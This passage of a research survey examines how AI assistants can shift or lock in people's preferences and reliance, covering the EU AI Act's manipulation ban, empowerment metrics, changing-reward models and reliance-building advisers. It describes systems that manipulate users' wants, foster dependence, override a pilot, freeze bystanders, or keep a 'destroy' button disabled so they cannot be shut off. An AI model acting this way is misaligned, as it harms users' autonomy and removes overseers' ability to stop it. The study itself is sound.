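All four conditions must hold, and the technique must plausibly cause the behaviour that leads to the harm. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission concludes that authorities should read the bans narrowly, but its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

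The techniques are much the same as those in the philosophical accounts. Subliminal techniques bypass reason, and deceptive ones are trickery. Pressure is covered by *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, which includes techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist". Nobody has to prove that the provider meant to cause harm. But according to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission applies the word "purposefully" to techniques that are designed to influence behaviour or objectively aim to do so, and merely incidental manipulation may fall outside. A provider could try this defence if its assistant had learned from its training data to plead with customers. The defence would work less well for false stories, because the Commission's guidelines list deceptive techniques separately.

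The condition that matters most for Mira is harm. Recital 29 describes significant harms as sufficiently important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. If the assistant lies to her and she overpays by a few euros a month, that is probably not enough, and there may be no harm at all if the provider is the best one for her anyway. EU consumer law may still help her, since the recital notes that it bans unfair commercial practices that cause economic harm, whether or not they involve AI.

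### A slow change with no harmful decision

Now suppose the assistant never lies. Over ten years of pleasant daily conversation, Mira comes to value convenience more and more, until she no longer considers leaving, though she doesn't make a bad decision on any particular day.

Parts of the legal material suggest that the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation could cover systems that gradually change what people want. Recital 29 mentions harms "that may be accumulated over time". The Commission's guidelines say that people can be unaware of how subliminal techniques affect their "value- and opinion-formation", so the Commission has considered changes in values as well as single purchases. The ban also covers distortion that a provider causes unintentionally.

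The article's wording supports the opposite conclusion. It requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken, and although the recital allows for harm that builds up over time, it does not remove that requirement. Mira's ability to make an informed decision also seems intact. She could know every fee the rival charges and still renew, because what she cares about has changed. Full information does not undo this kind of influence, so a legal test based on informed decisions is likely to miss it. The provider could add that being pleasant is ordinary business. The recital says that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

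A regulator's best argument would probably rely on the renewals. Each year Mira decides to stay, and if the rival is €150 a year cheaper, ten renewals cost her €1,500. The regulator could cite a series of decisions and a growing harm, but would still have to prove that the assistant used a prohibited technique and that Mira would otherwise have left. If an assistant slowly changed what someone wanted from friendship or politics, with no contract to renew, the regulator would have even less evidence of a decision or harm. As currently worded, point (a) does not cover a change of wants that leads to no identifiable decision and no significant harm.

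Nobody has tested this reading. About a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

Point (b) of the same article may protect some people more broadly. It bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires materially distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't mention informed decisions or decisions the person would not otherwise have taken. Mira's anxious fellow customers might not qualify unless their anxiety amounts to a disability, but a child could qualify by age. If a ten-year-old had gradually stopped wanting to see other children because she preferred her assistant's company, a regulator could point to a change in her behaviour, and plausibly to a harm, without having to identify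 when she decided anything.

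## Formal metrics: human power as an objective for AI systems

The EU's ban limits what developers' systems may do to people. Some AI researchers instead design systems whose objective is to keep people powerful. If Mira's assistant scored higher when it opened options for her and lower when it closed them, regulators would have less misbehaviour to catch.

Most of these objectives are *goal-agnostic*, meaning that they cover many goals a person might have without estimating which ones the person has. Designers choose this approach because people's goals change and are hard to infer from behaviour, and an assistant that guesses wrong can get in the way. But a measure that leaves out what people want may stay the same when someone else changes what they want.

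### Empowerment and the assistants built on it

In machine learning, a person's *empowerment* is the capacity of their actions to determine what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005. They took it from information theory, where the capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry. Here the person's action is the message, and the later state of the world is what arrives:

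E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where s is the present situation, A is the person's action, S′ is the state that results, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum runs over all the probabilities with which the person might pick their actions.

Mira has three actions, and each leads for certain to a different outcome. The maximum comes from picking each a third of the time, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Because the formula refers to choices she could make, the score stays at 1.58 however the assistant changes what she wants.

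Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned this measure into an objective by adding it to an assistant's reward:

R = R_original + c · E_human

R_original covers general requirements such as not bumping into things, and c sets how much the person's empowerment counts. In one simulation, four heavy blocks trap a person in the middle of a grid. The assistant can move the blocks but isn't told where the person wants to go. The empowerment-based assistant got the person to the goal in all 100 trials. A rival assistant that tried to infer the goal, with every square as a candidate, succeeded in half. It sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited next to it and gave no further clues. When the rival had only two candidates and one was right, it always succeeded, and the person needed fewer steps (2.57 on average, against 4.8 with the empowerment-based assistant).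 So empowerment seems to protect against wrong guesses about the goal, but it can be slower.

Channel capacity is slow to compute, so for a study in which real users tried to land a simulated spacecraft, Du and colleagues replaced it with a rougher measure, the variety of end states in randomly simulated runs. Assistance based on this measure still raised the users' success rate. Franzmeyer and others simplify the problem differently, with an assistant that increases the number of choices open to another agent. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), this assistant needs to know only the other agent's possible states, not its actions. If such a measure counts what Mira could reach, it too stays the same when her wants change.

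*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a different measure, called *effective empowerment*. It drops the maximum and uses the probabilities with which the person actually acts, partly because an assistant can only observe what people do. The paper's assistant did well with simulated partners in a cooking game. In one cramped kitchen, it scored 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 5 for Du and colleagues' method.

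For Mira, effective empowerment equals Suppes's entropy in bits. It falls from 1.49 to 0 once she always keeps the assistant, whether influence or discovery led her to do so. It would also be 0 if she had firmly preferred the rival all along.

Effective empowerment is highest, at 1.58, when someone chooses evenly among the three options. An assistant that maximised it and could affect Mira's wants would therefore do best by keeping her undecided.

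Myers and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, high effective empowerment guarantees that the person earns a high reward on average. One assumption is that the person's possible rewards cover all states evenly, which stops being true when a system has steered everyone towards the same want. The guarantee also sets only a minimum, which is almost uninformative when the score is 0, so Mira could score 0 and still be perfectly happy.

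### Comparing the system on and off

Alex Turner's non-obstruction, the idea behind his test for manipulation, compares what people can achieve with an AI system on and off. For a goal P, let pol(P) be what the person does when they have that goal, and let V be the value they can then expect, judged by P. The system is non-obstructive over a set of goals if, for every P in the set,

V(pol(P), system on) ≥ V(pol(P), system off)

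Turner illustrates this with a small game. Without the AI, a person can choose between doughnuts and dogs. When the AI is switched on, it chooses the ending instead, and it can also choose pancakes. Whichever ending it picks, it obstructs somebody. If it picks pancakes, for example, a person who likes dogs best would have been better off leaving it switched off. An AI that gave the person money and then shut itself down could be non-obstructive even for people with opposite goals.

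For Mira, the result depends on how one reads pol(P). Let P be the goal "use the rival", worth 10 if she does and 4 otherwise. On one reading, Mira starts with this goal, but talking to the assistant every day persuades her to keep the assistant. The value is then 4 with the assistant on and 10 with it off, meaning that she never had it, so the assistant is obstructive. On the other reading, Mira pursues the rival throughout. Nothing stops her, so the value is 10 either way and the assistant's influence makes no difference. Turner seems to intend the first reading, because he judges his shoe shopper by the tastes the shopper began with.

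Read that way, non-obstruction evaluates an AI against every want a person might have started with. It can also allow true warnings, as long as the goals describe what Mira cares about and not which provider she uses. An honest report that the rival is failing helps a Mira who wants her savings to be safe, while false stories about a sound rival harm a Mira who wants low fees.

The requirement is strict, though. A critic of Turner's proposal imagines people who can't yet tell whether they want P or Q and are following a plan that suits Q perfectly and P badly. An AI system could suggest another plan that is 99% as good for Q and far better for P. Suggesting it would slightly lower what they can achieve if they want Q, so non-obstruction seems to forbid it. Turner replies that he offers non-obstruction as a way of thinking about what we want from AI systems, not as a rule for them to follow,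 and he accepts that nobody can compute how a person would act on every possible goal. He also allows a small slack in the inequality.

Slack is a problem when influence is slow, because an assistant that shifts Mira's wants only a little each year could pass every comparison with the year before. Turner describes something similar with a series of systems that get people to click on adverts. Each system makes people slightly less able to pursue their own goals. A weak but helpful system that arrives later then counts as non-obstructive, although everyone is worse off than before the series began. He would therefore compare new systems with conditions before the series, such as those of the early twenty-first century.

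### Counting the goals a person can attain

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes measuring power by the goals people can attain. The paper tests the idea in a small grid world where a locked door blocks a person's path. In all five training runs, a robot that didn't know the person's goal learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives much of a revised measure from axioms, as economists had done for rankings of option sets.

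A goal here is any set of states of the world that a person might want to bring about. C(g) scores how well the person would attain goal g if they had it:

- C(g) = 1 if the goal already holds.
- Otherwise, C(g) = γ × the expected value of C(g) one step later, where γ is slightly below 1 and discounts delay.
- C(g) = 0 if everything has ended without the goal being attained.

For a single step without discounting, C(g) is simply the probability of attaining g. The person's power, in bits, is then

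I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ is above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, which favours reliability. Two goals that a person would certainly attain give 1 bit, whereas four goals that they would each attain half the time give 0.

Mira would certainly attain any of her three goals, so her power is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the same as her channel capacity. If every goal is either certain or impossible, the formula gives the logarithm of the number of attainable goals, so it ranks situations as Pattanaik and Xu's count does. If the list of goals treats a renamed service as a new goal, the formula also has the same problem with duplicates as that count.

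The two measures give different results when people can't make good use of their actions. In an online debate about empowerment, one critic imagined forcing a person to sit at a box that encrypts whatever they do and uses the output to decide the fate of the universe. The person's actions would make an enormous difference, but they couldn't use them to get anything. Scrambling the labels on Mira's three buttons would create a small version of this problem. Each button still leads to a definite provider, so her channel capacity is 1.58. But since she has to guess, she attains each goal with probability ⅓, and Heitzig and Potham's measure gives log₂ (3 × 1/9), or −1.58.

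For a similar reason, their measure, unlike channel capacity, does not always rise with the number of options. They calculate that the best menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β describes how reliably the person picks the option that serves their goal. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options.

### What the measures register for Mira

Here are the scores in bits for one year's choice:

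| What happens | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Heitzig and Potham |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her wants are unsettled and every option is open | 1.58 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| The assistant makes her want "keep" | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| She discovers for herself that she wants "keep" | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| She keeps the assistant whatever she wants | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Somebody scrambles the labels | 1.58 | 1.58 | −1.58 |
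| Her two other options close | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three measures distinguishes influence from discovery. Channel capacity reflects only the closures. Effective empowerment falls as soon as Mira's behaviour becomes predictable, and the closures do not change it further.

Heitzig and Potham's measure accounts for habit better. If Mira renews without thinking even when she would prefer the rival, she fails to attain two of her three possible goals, and her power falls to 0. If she manages to leave half the times she wants to, her power is log₂ (1 + ¼ + ¼), or 0.58.

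But the same events can fit two rows of the table. Suppose Mira decides every January to leave, and by February the assistant has always talked her out of it. If her goal changed in February, she still attains whatever she wants, and her power is 1.58. If leaving was her goal and she never carries it out, her power is 0. The formula takes as an input a model of how people behave under each goal, so whoever builds that model chooses between these two readings, perhaps without noticing. The assistant's influence would show up in the result if the model used the goals customers stated in January, but not if it updated those goals in February.

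### No reward for changing wants, and no penalty

Heitzig and Potham's measure has the advantage of ignoring people's actual goals. It gives 1.58 whichever provider Mira prefers, so a system that maximises it gains nothing directly from changing her mind, whereas a system rewarded for satisfying her current wants can gain by changing them.

A system also loses nothing under this measure by influencing what people want, which matters if it has other objectives, as a commercial assistant surely would. Heitzig and Potham mention that developers could use their measure as a limit on a system that pursues something else. If Mira's provider trained its assistant to win renewals on condition that her power never falls, the assistant could no longer make leaving impossible, but it could still make her want to stay. The limit might therefore push it towards the form of influence that the measure doesn't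 register.

Heitzig and Potham warn that their system might mislead people about how others will behave if people would coordinate worse with true beliefs. They suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about one another and what the system predicts. This would discourage such deception, but the system could still change what people want without giving them any false beliefs.

The obvious remedy is to tell the system what people want. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way in which it starts out ignorant, learns about people's actual goals and weights the sum accordingly:

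I = log₂ Σ w(g) · C(g)^ζ

For Mira, let w(g) be three times the estimated probability that she has goal g, so that equal probabilities give back the original formula. Before the assistant influences her, the weights are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. If her two options other than "keep" close then, her power falls from 1.58 to log₂ 1.5, or 0.58. If the assistant first makes her want "keep" and the estimate is updated to match, the weights become 3, 0 and 0, and closing the other two options does not reduce her power.

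The order matters here too. If the options close first, Mira has 0.58 bits, and changing her wants then brings her back to 1.58. The system gains a full bit by persuading her to like the only thing left. An intermediate version could average the estimate with equal probabilities:

| How the goals are weighted | Closures after the influence | Influence after the closures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally, ignoring actual wants | −1.58 | 0 |
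| Half equally, half by estimated wants | −0.58 | +0.68 |
| Entirely by estimated wants | 0 | +1.00 |

Further down the table, the measure gives less protection to options Mira doesn't want and more reward to the system for changing her wants. Heitzig and Potham propose adjusting how fast the system learns and unlearns people's goals, which would move a design up or down the table. Basing the weights on Mira's earlier wants would remove the reward for persuasion, but those wants go out of date as she learns.

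### Power that people never use

An objective that rewards future power also gives a system a reason to discourage choices that use power up. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have far fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that hinders them from having children. In the spacecraft game, Du and colleagues found that if empowerment counted for too much, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, since landing would end the craft's ability to go anywhere else.

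The critics in the online debate objected that an AI system of this kind would favor people accumulating resources and never spending them. Suppose Mira has €10,000 that she could spend on a long trip. Her savings grow by 5% a year, and her AI assistant discounts the future by 3% a year. Waiting a year multiplies the discounted value of her money by 1.05/1.03, or about 1.02, so the assistant advises her to wait. The calculation is the same every year, so the assistant always advises her to wait another year.

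A defender of empowerment replied that such conflicts arise only because people discount the future more heavily than the system does. If Mira discounts the future by 8% a year, waiting a year multiplies the value by 1.05/1.08, or about 0.97, so she should go now. The system could adopt her discount rate, or it could use empowerment for the long term and learned human values for the short term.

This solves the arithmetic problem, but a suitable discount rate may be hard to find. Another participant pointed out that a system will hover if it looks only a little way ahead and hoard if it looks too far. A system can also influence a person's patience. The defender conceded that an AI system maximising someone's empowerment might have an incentive to change that person's discount rate to match its own. If so, an objective designed not to depend on people's preferences could still reward a system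 for changing one of them.

Heitzig and Potham expect their system to ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible. They expect it to obey once the person confirms, because otherwise the person couldn't get that thing done at all. In their worked example, the system asks for confirmation once if the person makes mistakes 10% of the time. The example assumes that the system values only present power and has committed itself to obeying a confirmed order.

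A system that looks further ahead may have reason not to obey. Suppose managing alone is irreversible, and each year there is a 20% chance that Mira will choose it if she still can. If the assistant allows this, she has 1.58 bits a year until she makes the choice and 0 from then on. If it removes the option, she has two left, or 1 bit every year. Add up the bits she can expect:

| | Over five years | Over six years |
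| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant leaves the option open | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| The assistant removes it | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Over six years or more, removing the option gives the higher total. This sum simplifies the full formula, which gives more weight to years of low power and so should favour removing the option even sooner.

By the same arithmetic, the assistant would score even higher if it left the option open and got Mira not to want it, because she would then have 1.58 bits every year. Heitzig and Potham's design makes this hard to plan, because the system does not estimate people's actual goals and allows for all possible ones. A system with a learned model of human behaviour might still learn that certain conversations make irreversible choices rarer. The objective would then reward influencing what people want, though only indirectly.

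Leaving the assistant for good is also an irreversible choice. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person can press a button to pause the system or a button to destroy it. They find that in most cases the system would leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because the person would permanently lose its help. They say it isn't clear whether this is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases human power by their measure. Mira, for example, would be able to suspend her assistant but not cancel it. They also suggest making the system assume that it might break down, so that it has a reason not to let people depend on it too much.

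### When helping one person weakens another

The measures so far have covered only the person the assistant serves. Yang and colleagues studied the effect on a *bystander*, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant isn't trying to help. They generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes out of people's way. For each layout, they compared the bystander's effective empowerment under a trained assistant with that under one that acted at random.

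An assistant trained to maximise the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. One trained to infer the user's goal and help with it did so in 49% to 96%. The 96% came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues think these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. In other layouts the harm was less direct. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run.

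The bystanders in these simulations follow a fixed rule for reaching their goals, so a change in what they want can't explain their loss of empowerment. Outside a simulation, such a change could explain it, because effective empowerment also falls when a bystander makes up their mind.

Training the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user's reward fell significantly, and the method requires someone to decide how much each person's empowerment should count.

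Heitzig and Potham address that question by combining everyone's power in a formula that gives extra weight to people who have little:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

The sum runs over all the people affected, I is each person's power, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. If two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, taking away one person's last choice lowers P, however much power the other gains. But with three people who start with 1 bit each, P rises if one loses that bit and the other two each end up with more than 2 bits. If ξ were 2, P would fall in that case too.

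Including bystanders also lets a goal-agnostic measure detect some effects of influence. Suppose the assistant persuades so many customers like Mira to stay that the rival goes out of business. Mira's neighbour, who has never used the assistant and was happy with the rival, now has two options instead of three, so the neighbour's power falls from 1.58 bits to 1. The measure would record this loss only after the rival had closed, and would record nothing while the assistant was changing its customers' minds.

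## Models and simulations: AI systems that move preferences and reliance

Unlike many ordinary training objectives, Heitzig and Potham's measure of power gives an AI system no direct reason to change what people want. To identify the objectives that give such a reason, researchers have built models in which a system's actions can change what people want or how much they rely on its advice.

### When the scoring rule can change

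Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving it a score, called a *reward*, for each thing it does. The usual mathematical model, a Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one situation to the next, and a fixed rule for scoring the results. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the scoring rule change. In their *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, the system's action a can change the person's state of mind θ as well as the outside situation s:

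(s′, θ′) ~ T(· | s, θ, a)

T gives the probabilities of the next situation and the next state of mind. Each state of mind θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same action can score well under one and badly under another. A state of mind here includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because methods that learn rewards from people's behaviour can't reliably separate them.

In the paper's main example, a recommender system can show a user called Bob (not Costella's would-be doctor) conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system then leaves him alone, he goes back to his original wants. He scores each round as follows:

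| | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By his original wants | 10 | −100 |
| By his converted wants | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at the time. The first exposure scores −100, because he still has his original wants, and every later one scores 100. Leaving him alone scores 10 a round. Over two rounds, leaving him alone scores 20 and converting him scores 0. Over three rounds, converting him scores 100 against 30, and over ten rounds 800 against 100. So a system that plans at least three rounds ahead will convert him and keep him converted, without taking away any of his options, although by his original wants those ten rounds are worth −1,000.

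According to Carroll and colleagues, to say the system should convert Bob because he ends up so satisfied is to assume that satisfaction can be added up over time and compared between the old Bob and the new one. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Bob also can't protect himself by exaggerating his dislike. If he scored exposure at −10,000, his converted self could raise his own score in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

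The same numbers also describe a more appealing case. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged while she is tired (−100) but is glad of it once she is energised (100). Any rule that uses only these numbers must therefore either convert Bob and nudge Diana, or leave both alone. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant and express it as rewards.

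### What goes wrong with the original wants

If a system's score depends only on what people wanted at the start, it seems to have no reason to change their wants. This works for Bob if someone recorded his wants before he saw any conspiracy theories. If they recorded them afterwards, the best policy is to keep showing him more, and to convert him again if he somehow returns to his old self and wants to stop. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Updating the record regularly may not help, because a converted Bob would ask for more each time. A provider that first recorded Mira's wants in her third year with the assistant would have the same problem.

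Judging outcomes by people's earlier wants stops an AI system from gaining by persuasion as such, but the system may still change people's wants while giving them what they used to want. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, though writing would make him miserable. A system that follows his original wants should push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores −10 every round, but the system keeps pushing because the original Derek would have approved.

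### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose wants are used to score each round. The table shows the best policy under each objective in three cases. In the clickbait case, a user at first enjoys clickbait, then becomes disillusioned with everything the system recommends.

| Objective | Wants that score each round | Bob or Diana | Derek | Clickbait |
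| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | those the person has in that round | change them | leave him alone | ordinary news until the last round |
| Final | those the person ends up with | change them | push him, except in the last round | ordinary news |
| Initial | those the person started with | leave them alone | push him | clickbait |
| Natural shifts | those the person would have had without the system | leave them alone | push him | clickbait |
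| Constrained real-time | those of the moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | leave them alone | leave him alone | ordinary news |
| Myopic | those of the moment, looking one round ahead | leave them alone | push him | clickbait |
| Privileged | one set that the designer has chosen as correct | depends on the choice | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous | every set the person could come to have | leave them alone | leave him alone | ordinary news |

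The real-time and final objectives both reward a system for making people easier to please. The final objective is more dangerous because it ignores the person's initial objections, so the system is rewarded for converting Bob even in a single round. Companies already use methods similar to both. Recommender systems trained on clicks come close to the real-time objective. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, comes close to the final one, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

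A system that serves the wants a person would have had without it avoids lock-in, because people's wants keep changing on their own. But it can't help anyone become wiser than they would have become alone, and it still pushes Derek into poetry. A rule against altering how people's wants develop prevents that push, but in most of the paper's examples the only policy that satisfies the rule is to do nothing.

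A myopic system doesn't plan far enough ahead to convert Bob, but it serves clickbait because it counts the click and ignores the disillusionment that follows. A system with a longer horizon takes that disillusionment into account, and avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to influence people slowly and benefit from it, so changing the horizon can't remove every incentive to influence people.

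The privileged objective works if the designer has chosen the right wants. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is an objective of this kind.

Carroll and colleagues propose the unambiguous objective, ParetoUD, to permit good influence without defining it. A policy qualifies if it is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of wants the person could come to have. The system must choose a qualifying policy such that no other qualifying policy is better by some of those sets of wants and at least as good by the rest. Lowering Mira's fees would qualify if no version of her minds paying less. Persuading her to stay would not, because a Mira who prefers the rival would get 4 instead of 10.

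ParetoUD is stricter than Turner's non-obstruction, which lets people with different goals act differently. It requires a single course of events to be acceptable under every set of wants. For example, if one version of Diana would rather stay on the sofa, the trainer must say nothing.

ParetoUD can also select unpleasant methods. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, and the system can raise his aim only by making him anxious about dehydration. Under ParetoUD, the system frightens him into aiming for three so that he drinks two. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. The influence counts as unambiguous under ParetoUD because all of Charlie's possible selves prefer the outcome, and the objective doesn't depend on how the system achieved it.

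All of this assumes that the designer knows every set of wants a person might have, how the system's actions would change those wants, and what would happen if the system did nothing. Real designers would have to estimate these things, but the objectives fail in the examples even with perfect information.

### Advice that anyone can ignore

People can also lose control over what they do while their wants stay the same, by following advice without checking it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI adviser that can only send messages, which the person may always ignore. *Reliance*, written ε, is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. Two equations describe what happens in each round t:

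xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) · T₀(· | xₜ) + εₜ · D(· | xₜ, mₜ)

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) · εₜ + η(mₜ) · (1 − εₜ)

In the first equation, x is the person's situation. With probability 1 − ε they do what they would have done anyway, and T₀ describes where that leads. With probability ε they follow the message m, and D describes where that leads. The second equation updates reliance. Each round, a fraction δ of existing reliance fades, and the message turns a fraction η of the person's remaining independence into reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η.

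Oberman gives the example of a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. Because the assistant is usually right, the driver stops checking. A year later, the driver still goes to the same places but follows every turn the assistant gives and couldn't find the way alone.

The model defines a person's power as the value they can guarantee themselves whatever the adviser says:

W(x, ε) = max over the person's plans of [min over the adviser's messages of V]

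V is the value the person can expect, judged by their original wants. Suppose each round they can do a hard task they care about, worth 1, or an easy one worth 0. Alone, they would always do the hard one. If the adviser always recommends the easy one, they get 1 − ε a round on average, which is the most they can guarantee. Oberman proves that more reliance never increases this guarantee, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person might do.

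If a kind adviser always recommends the hard task, the person gets 1 a round, but the guarantee is still 1 − ε because they could not fully resist if the advice turned bad. Like Pettit's non-domination, this measure counts power over someone even when nobody uses it. But the formula leaves out people who use advice to make a different plan of their own, such as a driver who infers from the recommended turn that there is traffic ahead, so it can overstate their loss.

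### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

The adviser in this model receives approval from the user each round and tries to maximise the total. It can send the most helpful answer, or one that builds reliance but gets slightly less approval that round. Building reliance can raise the total only because Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an adviser second-guess it less and rate the same answer more highly.

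In the numerical example, a reliance-building message costs 0.1 of approval. Sent to someone who doesn't yet rely on the adviser, it raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. The adviser discounts each round by a factor of 0.95, and reliance does not fade during a session. In a session of 15 rounds, building reliance in the first round brings in

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

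which is less than it costs. A sixteenth round raises the return to 0.102, so sending the message now pays. An adviser following the best policy therefore builds no reliance in 15-round sessions and does in 16-round ones.

This is a change in incentive, and the harm at that point is tiny. Extending the calculation to other lengths shows how it grows:

| Length of session | Reliance-building messages | Reliance at the end |
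| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 rounds | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds | 1 | 1% |
| 30 rounds | 12 | 11% |
| No limit | 64 | 47% |

With no limit on session length and a discount factor of 0.99, reliance would reach 90%. If the discount factor were below about 0.91, the adviser would never build reliance, however long the session. A safety test that used only short conversations could therefore pass a system that behaves quite differently in a long relationship.

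### Which safeguards limit the loss

Oberman compares three safeguards:

- *A check at launch* certifies that users' reliance is low and that no single message can move their behaviour by more than their current reliance. This sets no useful limit on the loss. Every message passes automatically, because people can't follow advice more often than they follow advice, and reliance itself goes on rising.
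- *A cap* keeps reliance below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. This does limit how much of the guarantee people can lose.
- *A reset* returns reliance to a low level after a set number of rounds. If the sessions are short enough, the adviser has no incentive to build reliance. The reset doesn't limit how far reliance could rise within a session if an adviser built it anyway.

A cap provides only a weak general limit on how much a person can lose. With a discount factor of 0.95, a person can get at most 20 in total. A cap of 1% guarantees that they lose no more than 4 of that, and a cap of 5% guarantees nothing. In the example with two tasks, the actual loss is much smaller, at 5% of the value.

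Neither a cap nor a reset undoes past harm. If reliance stays at a cap of 1% and the adviser recommends the same irreversible mistake every round, the person has a 63% chance of making it within 100 rounds. Both safeguards also restrict good advice, and neither restores skills lost through disuse.

A reset may also be harder to carry out than it sounds, because it has to reduce the user's reliance on the assistant. Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but deleting an assistant's memory of Mira would not necessarily break her habit of doing what it says.

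The model covers habit, and Oberman explicitly leaves changing wants to future work. If Mira checked every recommendation but the assistant had changed what she was looking for, her reliance would be 0 and her guarantee would be intact, so this measure would show no loss of power.

### Protecting people's ability to revise their wants

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat changing wants as the main problem. Drawing on psychology and economics, they argue that people have several layers of preference (momentary urges, practical goals, a sense of who they are, and abstract values) and form them partly through the tools they use. An AI system can't avoid influencing this process, so they want rules for how it does so. In their proposal, the system tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

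- *Inner coherence*: it must not set a person's layers of preference too strongly against one another.
- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end, the person must not regret how things went beyond some tolerated amount.
- *Bounded influence*: the person's preferences must stay within a set distance of where they would have been under a chosen baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the system must not increase the factual errors on which people's preferences depend.
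- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it should preserve their ability to shape their own future.

Kanwal and Tran say that a system can't assess this last ability from external options alone, and that it must also avoid narrowing people's "evaluative or epistemic flexibility", meaning their capacity to change their values and beliefs. An assistant that left all three of Mira's options open but made her unable to take the rival seriously would violate this constraint.

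But the constraint applies when the system is unsure what the person wants, and an assistant that makes Mira certain of what she wants also removes its own uncertainty. Kanwal and Tran don't give a formula for flexibility, so a designer would have to decide how to measure it and whether to protect people whose wants seem settled.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective, since Bob, once converted, would approve of the change. Bounded influence is more useful against slow change. Suppose Mira's chance of wanting "keep" would stay at 0.5 without the assistant, but the assistant raises it by 0.05 a year until it reaches 1 after ten years. The constraint compares her chance each year with the 0.5 baseline rather than with the previous year, so the drift would exceed a limit of 0.2 in the fifth year. A second limit applies to the sum of the gaps over time, so a lasting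 change counts for more than a brief one.

A designer still has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for an educational system, and they accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They present the framework as a sketch, without experiments.

They also criticise ParetoUD, saying that inaction always satisfies it. Inaction always meets the requirement to be no worse than inaction, but it fails ParetoUD whenever some other policy is better than inaction by at least one set of wants and no worse by any. They are right that such a policy will often be hard to find.

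### Training on the reactions of simulated users

These models show what a perfect optimiser would do, and simulations can test whether real training methods find the same strategies. Recommender systems that plan far enough ahead have an incentive to make users easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses records of past behaviour to train a model that predicts, before a new recommender is deployed, how it would change users' preferences. A designer can then define a "safe" region, such as the changes that would have happened anyway, and penalise changes outside it. In simulations, the method gave good estimates of users' hidden preferences and their responses to new recommenders.

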